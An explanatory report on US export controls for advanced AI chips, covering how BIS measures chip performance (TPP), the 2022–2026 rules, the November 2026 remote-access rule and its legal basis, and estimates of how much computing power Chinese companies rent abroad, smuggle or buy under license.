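# Enforcing AI chip export controls on cloud access and small orders

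## What do the US chip controls restrict, and how do they count computing power?

The United States restricts sales of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls as part of the much broader Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS first applied them to AI chips in October 2022. A company barred from buying the chips can try to rent time on them in a data center in another country, and a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts much of that renting. Small orders are the other concern. A January 2025 rule would have allowed them without a license, but it was never enforced and has been withdrawn.

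The stated reason for the controls is military. In the rule that began them, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS cited the resources that China's government had put into modernizing its armed forces, partly through "military-civil fusion", a strategy of drawing civilian technology into defense. BIS expanded the argument in its follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), saying that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance.

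### Exports, reexports and transfers

BIS can require a license for something only if it is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines this as covering everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and certain goods made abroad with US parts or technology. Being subject to the EAR gives BIS jurisdiction but does not by itself create a license requirement, so the seller has to check whether another part of the rules requires a license for the item, destination, buyer or use.

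An export is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, such as sending a server full of AI chips from California to Japan. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when the Japanese owner ships the server on to Vietnam. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country, as when the Vietnamese buyer sells the server to another firm in Vietnam. Putting the server to a new use also counts as a transfer, even if nobody sells or moves it. This matters for data centers, which keep their hardware in place for years while their customers come and go.

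Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, even though nothing is shipped. This provision concerns knowledge and does not refer to computing power.

### When a seller needs a license

A license is BIS's permission for a transaction, and BIS can require one because of the destination, the end user or the end use.

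The simplest restriction is by destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and a controlled chip headed for a listed country needs a license, largely regardless of who ordered it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the list under the November 2026 rule covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (D:5 being the arms-embargoed countries), plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US.

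An end-user requirement depends instead on who the buyer is. BIS's Entity List names organizations that need licenses even when others in the same country do not. Under a broader test for AI chips, a buyer is also a restricted company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the buyer's own offices are. A Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary is therefore restricted, even though Japan is not a listed destination.

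With an end-use control, the license requirement depends on how the item will be used. Such controls usually apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under the EAR means either actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability. Under the October 2022 rule, for example, sellers needed a license for a range of chips and computers, including ones well below the AI-chip class, if they knew the goods would go into a supercomputer in China (Mondaq, 2022). BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet.

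A license requirement is not a ban, at least on paper, because BIS reviews applications under a stated policy. Under the 2023 rule, it presumed it would deny chip licenses for Macau and the D:5 countries. It presumed it would approve them for the other listed countries unless the buyer was a restricted company.

A license exception in the EAR lets a seller who meets its conditions ship without applying for the license that would otherwise be required. One exception that BIS created in 2023 covers weaker data-center chips and powerful chips not meant for data centers, such as gaming chips. To sell to China under this exception, the seller must notify the government. According to Mondaq (2023), the government then decides within 25 days whether the sale may go ahead or needs a license.

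### Why US rules follow chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A chip can go from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Singapore without entering the United States, so a law that covered only shipments from the US would not apply to it.

BIS controls chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* defines a direct product as the immediate product "produced directly by the use of technology or software". A foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain controlled technology or software. It is also subject to the EAR if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software. Major components include any equipment essential to production,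 such as testing machines. Because leading chip factories depend heavily on US-developed tools, nearly all advanced chips meet at least one of these tests.

The chip must also belong to a controlled class and be going to a destination that the rule covers. The EAR give controlled goods an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips carry ECCN 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them carry ECCN 4A090. The rule now covers destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this reach in November 2026 even though it removed most of the January 2025 rule. A chip that goes from Taiwan to France is subject to the EAR, but whether it needs a license depends on the destination, the end user and the end use.

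### Total processing performance

BIS decides which chips belong in ECCN 3A090 mainly by a number it calls total processing performance, or TPP. The entry as the agency reprinted it in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is most of what the chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. The formula includes the 2 because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs add up. If it can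 work at several bit lengths, the rules use the one that gives the highest TPP.

For Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that recurs in this subject as a yardstick, the peak rate is 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of it, 494.75:

TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

It is easy to double the datasheet number a second time by mistake, or to use a speed quoted for sparse data, meaning data with many zeros. Some chips can skip the zeros, and their makers may quote a higher speed for such data, but BIS uses the speed on dense data.

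A chip falls into the top class, 3A090.a, at a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100 has 3.3 times that. BIS illustrates the threshold with a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Both come to 4,800 because the formula counts half the precision at twice the speed as the same computing power.

Smaller chips can also fall into the top class, 3A090.a, if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is in 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more, which means a logic area of about 270 square millimeters or less. A lower class, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and middling density. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers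 are in neither class if their TPP is below 4,800.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of a group of chips, so a hundred H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 1.58 million. The November 2026 rule uses this sum for rented computing power, and its limit of 12 million works out to 758 H100s. TechCrunch put the figure at about 750, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

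TPP is a crude measure in some respects. It is a peak rate that real programs seldom reach, and it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter a great deal when thousands of chips work on one model. Because it is a rate, it also doesn't measure the total work a chip does. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 whether somebody uses it for an afternoon or a year.

### From October 2022 to October 2023

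The 2022 rule targeted China. BIS released it on October 7 and published it on October 13, and its chip and supercomputer controls took effect on October 21. It created the ECCNs for AI chips and for the computers that contain them. In that first version, a chip's classification depended on its processing performance and its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips.

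BIS rewrote the controls a year later, effective November 17, 2023. It dropped the bandwidth criterion and added one for performance density, so that buyers could not get around the threshold by combining a larger number of smaller chips. It also extended the destination requirement from China and Macau to more than forty countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, with a presumption of approval for most of them.

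The most important change here was the headquarters test, introduced in the 2023 rule. Until then, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in a country with no license requirement. Under the test, sellers anywhere in the world needed a license for chips going to, or "for", a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. According to Mondaq, the test was meant to stop such companies from getting controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. In the same rule, BIS asked for public comments on the risks posed by companies that rent out computing infrastructure.

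### How a customer rents chips

This is usually called remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's account, describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips, or any software or technology, from that company. Providers sell remote access in several forms, and what a provider can observe depends a good deal on the form the customer buys.

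In the most basic cloud service, the customer rents whole physical machines, called bare servers, and installs the operating system and everything that runs on it. The provider supplies the building, power, cooling and network connection. The provider knows who pays, how many machines the customer has and for how long, and it can measure electricity use and the volume of data going in and out. It normally cannot see which programs are running.

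With virtual machines, the next level up, the provider runs software called a hypervisor that divides a physical server into several simulated ones to rent out. The hypervisor lets the provider see in more detail how much processor time, memory and network capacity each customer uses. In principle, the provider could often read a customer's memory too, but contracts commonly forbid this, and encryption on some newer hardware makes it harder.

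On a managed platform, the customer submits code and data, or picks a ready-made model to adjust, and the provider's software schedules the work across the chips. The provider therefore has a log of each job's size and length, and often of the software used, and may also be storing the customer's data and finished model.

A customer can also buy only a model's output, sending questions over the internet and getting answers back without ever controlling a chip. The provider handles every question and answer in readable form, whether or not it keeps them, but it knows much less about what the customer does with the answers.

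So providers know more about how customers use the computers they rent when customers have less control over them. This makes enforcement harder, because a company that wants to train its own large model from scratch has good reason to rent bare servers or virtual machines, where the provider knows least. Resale makes it even harder to tell who the end user is, because a firm that sells model output may rent its servers from a second firm, whose records will show the reseller as the customer.

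### Rented access and small quantities

The basic definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer all concern an item that somebody ships, sends or puts to a new use, and a customer who logs in to a remote server receives no chip. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS guidance that, for this reason, providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that by the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers. BIS (2026) said the November rule aimed to stop anyone from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

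The TPP thresholds apply to each chip, so where a license is required, it is required even for a single H100. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. Its Low Processing Performance license exception would have let each recipient receive a set amount of TPP each year without a license. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. How well a per-recipient allowance limits purchases depends on how the rule defines a recipient, because a buyer that can pose as twenty companies can claim twenty allowances.

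## Is renting out a chip abroad the same as exporting it?

BIS first addressed this question in 2009, when it said that renting out a chip abroad was not the same as exporting it. Its November 2026 remote-access rule narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS now also maintains that some renting to Chinese companies has needed a license since 2023. Much of the disagreement is about whether the law applies to the rental itself or to the earlier shipment of the chips to the data center.

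### What BIS advised in 2009

In an advisory opinion, BIS tells one company how the EAR apply to facts the company has described. In October 2008, a company wrote to BIS about cloud computing and grid computing, which runs a customer's programs on a loose group of scattered machines. BIS (2009) replied on January 13, 2009 that providing computing capacity was a service and was outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

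Under this reasoning, only what passes from the provider to the customer matters. A provider that sent the customer controlled software, or an unpublished manual on how to use the system, would be exporting those things. The software customers generally had to download was open source, which did not count. Because the service was outside the EAR, the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter of the customer's results, because the customer got the main benefit of sending them abroad.

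BIS left some limits in place. US persons need a license for any service they know will directly assist missile programs in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons programs anywhere, and BIS said this applied to cloud services too.

Computers exported under License Exception APP had to be off limits to nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, "either physically or computationally". BIS said this condition still applied if a cloud provider owned the computers, even though the provider's service was outside the EAR. It made an allowance only for clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a given user was on. So by 2009 BIS was already restricting remote use of some computers as a condition of exporting them.

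Two more opinions followed. BIS's list of *Advisory Opinions* has an entry for January 11, 2011 on cloud computing and "deemed exports", the agency's term for showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back. DeButts (2014), writing on a legal blog, said this opinion completed the guidance on how companies could sell cloud computing and storage abroad without export authorization.

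These letters have limits as precedents. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might bring different obligations. The 2009 and 2014 questions also came from the provider's side, and neither covered what a company must do if it sells computers to a data center knowing the data center will rent them to someone who could not lawfully buy them.

### Chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China

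Under the headquarters test of October 2023, the hardware seller needed a license if the chips were "for an entity" that met the definition of a restricted company.

The word "for" has two possible meanings here. Suppose a Singapore company buys 1,000 H100s and rents them all to a company in Shanghai. Under the 2023 test, the chips need no license if a chip is "for" only the company that receives and owns it, but they do need one if it is also "for" the company that will use it.

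Lawyers and analysts at the time mostly took the first view. The law firm Covington's client note *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) said that the rule did not restrict infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the industry's name for renting out servers. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told BIS that the headquarters test already covered the most worrying case, a Chinese cloud company running its own data centers outside China. It treated US companies' sales of computing time to Chinese customers as a separate matter and advised against controlling them.

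BIS had invited that comment out of concern that China could use IaaS to undermine the controls. It then proposed, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that US IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. BIS based the proposal on executive orders that invoked emergency powers and put it in a part of the federal regulations outside the EAR.

Data centers in Southeast Asia rented to Chinese companies on the same understanding. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly state that "for an entity" included providing the chips' computing power as a service.

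### The policy statement of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issued a policy statement on training AI models for companies in China and other D:5 countries. According to the law firm Freshfields, BIS found that access to advanced chips for such training could enable prohibited military uses.

The statement covered shipping chips to a foreign cloud provider that would use them to train models for a restricted company. It also covered a provider deciding to use chips it already owned for such training, which BIS treated as an in-country transfer, and US persons supporting such training. BIS issued a separate list of red flags for sellers alongside the statement.

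The statement went further than the 2009 opinion, because under it a cloud provider could need a license based on what its customers did. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, the requirement arose when there was "knowledge" that the customer's model would serve a weapons of mass destruction program or a military-intelligence end use or user. A provider that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not obviously need a license, even if the retailer rented an entire data center.

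BIS addressed the subject again a year later, because its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had caused confusion. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from one section of the EAR to another, so some exporters wondered whether BIS had stopped enforcing the test as well.

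In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said that a license was still required for chips "for entities headquartered in" the D:5 countries or Macau. The law firm Crowell & Moring said this settled how the rule applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and did not mention remote users. The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, if they were otherwise complying with the EAR. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, noted that BIS did not define the term.

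### What BIS now says about the 2023 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote-access rule, sets the new limit of 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS also interprets the older control in the rule's preamble, the explanatory text before the regulations.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS wrote that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments whose final recipient or end user is a restricted company. BIS reads "for an entity" to also mean on behalf of one. In its two examples, the restricted company is either the purchaser, directly or indirectly, or the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center. BIS counts a company as the primary user if it uses more than half of the computing power.

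Unlike the new limit, the 50 percent test depends on a tenant's share of a data center's chips. A Chinese company that rents 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data center is the primary user, so the chips needed a license on BIS's reading, although 60 H100s have an aggregate TPP of only about 950,000. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, the same company could rent 40,000, with an aggregate TPP of about 633 million, and still not be the primary user. It is also unclear how BIS would treat two unrelated Chinese tenants with 40 percent each, because its wording refers to "an entity".

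BIS advised companies to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, a report of one's own breach that can reduce the penalty, if they had violated the requirement. A company that sold servers to a Malaysian data center in 2024 may have had good reason to think the sale was legal, but reporting it would give BIS evidence against the company. The company would lose the possible penalty reduction for disclosing the sale if it didn't report it and BIS found out.

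### Does the claim hold up?

The 2009 opinion was about the rental, while BIS's new reading is about the shipment of chips to the company that rents them out, so the two conflict less directly than they first seem to. The rental can be outside the EAR even when the shipment needs a license because of who will use the chips. The access condition in License Exception APP worked in roughly this way.

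The ordinary meaning of the word also gives BIS some support. If a data center orders 1,000 servers because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them for five years, most people would say the servers are for the Chinese company. The narrow reading would also have made the headquarters test easy to avoid, since a company barred from buying chips through its own Singapore subsidiary could have found an independent Singapore company to hold them instead.

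BIS's own conduct over the three years counts against it. If shipping chips for a remote customer using most of a data center already required a license in October 2023, it is odd that BIS did not mention this when it asked, in the same rule, how it should deal with IaaS. The question might have concerned customers using less than half of a data center. But BIS then missed two more good opportunities to state the requirement. In May 2025 it tied its warning about cloud providers to military and weapons uses, and in May 2026 it restated the headquarters test without explaining that "for" had this wider meaning.

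Even the new rule is ambiguous on this point, because BIS calls its control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls". That is consistent with the 50 percent reading, since the new control also applies to restricted companies that use less than half of a data center. Still, several law firms describe the rule as closing a gap. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the gap had allowed foreign users to reach US computing power. The Legal 500's article goes further, saying that before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to countries that could not receive the chips. WilmerHale is more cautious, saying the matter "had been less settled".

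This history is the basis of the fair-notice objection. US courts do not let an agency punish someone for conduct that a reasonable reader of its rules could not have known was forbidden. In the best-known case, *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the Environmental Protection Agency had fined General Electric over how it disposed of a toxic chemical. A federal appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation of its regulation as permissible but set aside the fine because the regulation had not given the company adequate warning.

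BIS could easily end up in the same position. Its reading of "for an entity" is permissible, and possibly the better one. But a seller charged over a 2024 shipment could point to the advisory opinions, the 2023 request for comments and published legal advice, and argue that hardly anyone outside the agency read the phrase that way. BIS would have a stronger case against a seller that knew the real buyer was a Chinese company using a local firm as a front. The objection is also weak for shipments after November 19, 2026, since exporters now know how BIS reads the phrase.

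BIS's claim in the preamble is narrower than a retroactive ban on renting computing power to China, which is how National Law Review treats it. Under the passage that Holland & Knight quotes, the older control did not apply to a Chinese company that rented a tenth of a large Malaysian data center in 2025, because the company was neither the purchaser nor the primary user.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

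The dispute over fair notice concerns past shipments. The other dispute is whether BIS has the legal power to continue what it is doing.

BIS's authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items", meaning goods, software and technology, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. It also covers certain activities of US persons, such as support for nuclear weapons, missiles, or foreign military and intelligence services. Computing time is not obviously an item, and a Malaysian company that rents it out is not a US person. BIS would therefore have had difficulty requiring a license for every sale of computing time to a Chinese company.

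It attached most of the requirements to the chips. This is easiest to defend when the chips have not yet shipped. BIS has long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with the goods, and it is fairly natural to also ask who will use a chip over the internet. If a government can block the export of a supercomputer to a weapons laboratory, it can presumably also block its export to a building next door that the laboratory will log in to.

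Treating a rental as an export is harder to defend when the chips are already in a foreign data center and the operator later takes on a Chinese customer. The chips don't move, so BIS relies on the concept of an in-country transfer. WilmerHale quotes BIS's position that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" is such a transfer. The operator could answer that it is still the end user and still uses the chips for the same purpose, renting them out.

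BIS's case is weakest for a data center that was already supplying a large Chinese customer when the rule took effect. BIS says the data center must get a license within 90 days if it wants to continue, but the chips arrived before the rule, and neither their use nor their user has changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specifically identify the prohibition this license would lift. BIS says a data center that doesn't get one will "face future export restrictions". That may be enough in practice, because data centers keep needing new chips, and BIS has much clearer power to withhold those than to punish the continued renting of old ones.

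National Law Review concludes that the new control does not by its terms cover computing power rented from a US data center, because the chips there have never left the country. If BIS treated logging in from Shanghai as an export, the server's location would not make this difference.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt. It would expand BIS's authority under ECRA to restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies such as AI chips "remotely through cloud computing services", according to a description that WilmerHale quotes. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law by November 18, when WilmerHale wrote about the rule, and it will lapse and have to be reintroduced if the Senate has not passed it when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

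BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill. According to WilmerHale, BIS apparently believed it needed a change in the statute to exercise this power. Opponents of the rule will certainly bring this up, which is awkward for BIS but not conclusive. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, particularly when they expect a lawsuit, and courts are wary of reading much into a bill's failure to pass.

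BIS can also regulate remote access less controversially by putting conditions in the licenses for the chips themselves. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) did this for certain chips by making customer checks part of the licensing terms. But this works only when a sale requires a license.

A court may not settle any of this soon. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. This helps explain how BIS could put the rule into effect before taking comments, which are due by January 18, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The exemption also makes it difficult to sue over the rule directly, so the first test could come when a company contests a BIS penalty.

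### Who wrote the rule

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had ordered and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

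This probably does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it and put it into the EAR, but it may matter more for the claim about 2023. When a regulation is ambiguous, courts sometimes accept the agency's interpretation, but under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie* that interpretation has to reflect the agency's own fair and considered judgment. If officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the passage on what "for an entity" has always meant, a company could argue that the interpretation was not BIS's own.

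### European and British law

The European Union and the United Kingdom control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, exporting includes sending goods out of the EU, transmitting software or technology electronically to people outside it, and making software or technology available to them in electronic form. A customer who only rents computing time receives none of these, so on the face of the text the rental is not an export, which is close to BIS's view in 2009. The regulation also covers technical assistance, which might be relevant because the definition includes "any other technical service". But the provider needs an authorization only in connection with listed items and particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in an embargoed country. British law kept a similar definition of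 export after the UK left the EU, and has its own controls on technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction. None of these provisions sets a general limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. US jurisdiction over the chips continues abroad, however, so a data center in Frankfurt that rents out enough H100s to a Chinese company may need a license from BIS even if it needs none from the German authorities.

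## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad, and does renting differ from owning?

Chinese companies probably rent computing power abroad equal to about a million H100s, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of all the AI computing power they have. Most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, and much of that is in Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore. These figures are outside researchers' estimates, because the data centers and their Chinese customers disclose very little.

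### The estimates

According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to data centers abroad would supply about 24 percent of China's computing power by the end of that year and 31 percent by the end of 2027. IFP estimated that about three quarters of the 2026 amount would come from Southeast Asia.

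IFP added up chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, measuring each in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the study, gives 1 million H100-equivalents of rented capacity in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million. By the end of 2027, IFP expected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million. On those numbers, rented capacity would nearly triple while the other three sources together grew by about two thirds. The 2026 share works out to 22 percent, not 24, and rounding probably accounts for most of the gap. IFP made the forecast before BIS issued the remote-access rule, so it is best read as an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

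Rented computing power is hard to measure, as IFP acknowledged. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) quotes IFP's explanation that Chinese companies can rent from cloud providers or contract for data center space, directly or through intermediaries. Providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much each one uses, so researchers have to start from the data centers they can identify and guess who the tenants are.

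*How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, compared two independent estimates of China's computing power. One added up the chips China could have obtained by every route, and the other worked backward from the computing power that Chinese models would need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk was confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of remote access and smuggling. At the time, it thought China rented more than a third of its computing power. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* had used a new model to lower that estimate to about a fifth.

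The November estimate of China's rented computing power is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to IFP's figure. If that is a fifth of China's total, the total is about 6 million, well above IFP's 4.6 million. The two estimates therefore differ more on how much computing power China has beyond what it rents. The similarity of the rental figures is encouraging but may partly reflect use of the same public reports.

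Rented chips matter more for training the largest models, which requires thousands of chips working together. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the computing power China can use for this training, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

Electricity figures are a poor substitute for chip counts. JPMorgan linked about 3.8 of the 12.7 gigawatts of data center projects in Malaysia to Chinese operators, according to Scenari Economici's *L'assedio dei microchip è fallito*. But the total includes early-stage projects that may never open. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports that Malaysian data centers also run social media and e-commerce services, which need few AI chips or none.

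### Who owns, runs and uses the chips

Usually a company from outside China owns and runs the hardware, and a Chinese company pays to use it. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had been moving the training of their newest language models to foreign-owned data centers in Singapore and Malaysia (relayed in Jacobs, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*). The shift began in April 2025, when the US government moved to tighten controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, concluded that the two companies seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way.

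The best-known arrangement is in Johor. DayOne, a Singapore-based developer, built the data centers, and Nvidia supplied the chips. Oracle, a US cloud company, offers computing services from the data centers. According to Hindustan Times' *South-East Asia makes an AI power grab*, most of Oracle's AI chip capacity in the region goes to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Under an ordinary cloud contract, Oracle would own the chips and ByteDance would never take possession of them.

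DayOne was once part of GDS, a Chinese data center company, which kept a 36 percent stake. A minority stake would not ordinarily make GDS the parent, so the stake alone would not make DayOne a restricted company. ChinaTalk reports that 69 percent of DayOne's revenue comes from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance.

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers abroad that seem to have Chinese tenants. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centers in Johor hold about 94 percent of the computing power at those sites. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres, which the US investment firm Bain Capital backs, runs the third. This concentration would make enforcement easier, but Epoch can track only the sites it can identify. It would probably miss a Chinese company renting a few thousand chips through a reseller.

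Some arrangements use smaller, less familiar providers. Scenari Economici, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Aolani Cloud, an official Nvidia partner, manages $2.5 billion of hardware in Malaysia and has ByteDance as its main customer.

Alibaba owns six data centers in Malaysia, but because its headquarters are in China, it needs a license to put controlled chips in them. According to ChinaTalk, a House disclosure of November 19, 2026, showed that Alibaba and ByteDance had applied for 1.12 million H200s (H100s with more and faster memory) for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned every application without acting on it. Those chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad.

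Alibaba planned to use Nvidia servers at a Malaysian site owned by another company, Vena Group, with a load of about 350 megawatts, according to Scenari Economici. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 350 megawatts would power about 250,000 of them.

The third large Chinese customer, Tencent, had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips for five years at Oracle's data center in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle canceled the lease in early November 2026, after US officials expressed concern and before BIS issued the remote-access rule. If the chips were at least as powerful as H100s, the lease was more than 130 times the rule's limit.

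### Smuggled chips and licensed sales

Chinese companies also obtain US-designed chips by smuggling them and by buying them under license. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end, and the rest of the estimate is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

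Trade records give some further evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so this is weaker evidence than the indictments.

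Smuggling and renting can also overlap. A chip in a Malaysian data center can serve a Chinese customer remotely, or someone can later ship it to China. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating alleged diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

Licensed sales grew quickly in 2026. In January, BIS began to consider applications to sell Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to China case by case. It approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, according to data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so if most of these were H200s and all of them arrived, they would provide nearly as much computing power as the entire rented pool.

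Some of the H200s offered to China may not have arrived. Asia Times reports that the Chinese authorities responded to the offer by asking big technology companies to consider Chinese-made chips first. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion in revenue from China for the half-year to July 26, 2026, about 7 percent of its total, according to Enikos' *Το μυστικό δίκτυο των μικροτσίπ*. That figure excludes chips that Chinese companies use outside China. Culper Research, an investment firm, put Chinese demand at more than 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year. Culper has bet on Nvidia's share price falling, so its estimate deserves some caution.

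Renting and buying also differ in the chips they provide. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 post, US rules prohibit sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200, to Chinese customers, and reportedly cap H200 licenses at 75,000 chips per customer. When the post appeared, cloud customers faced no cap and could use Blackwell. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that found signs that Blackwell chips were used for six leading models from four Chinese developers. If so, those developers must have either rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

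### What can the United States take back?

The main argument for tolerating rentals over sales is that the United States can end a rental. It can't recover a chip from Shanghai, but it can threaten a data center's supply of new chips, and a few large data centers hold most of the known capacity. The canceled Tencent lease suggests pressure can work even without a formal order.

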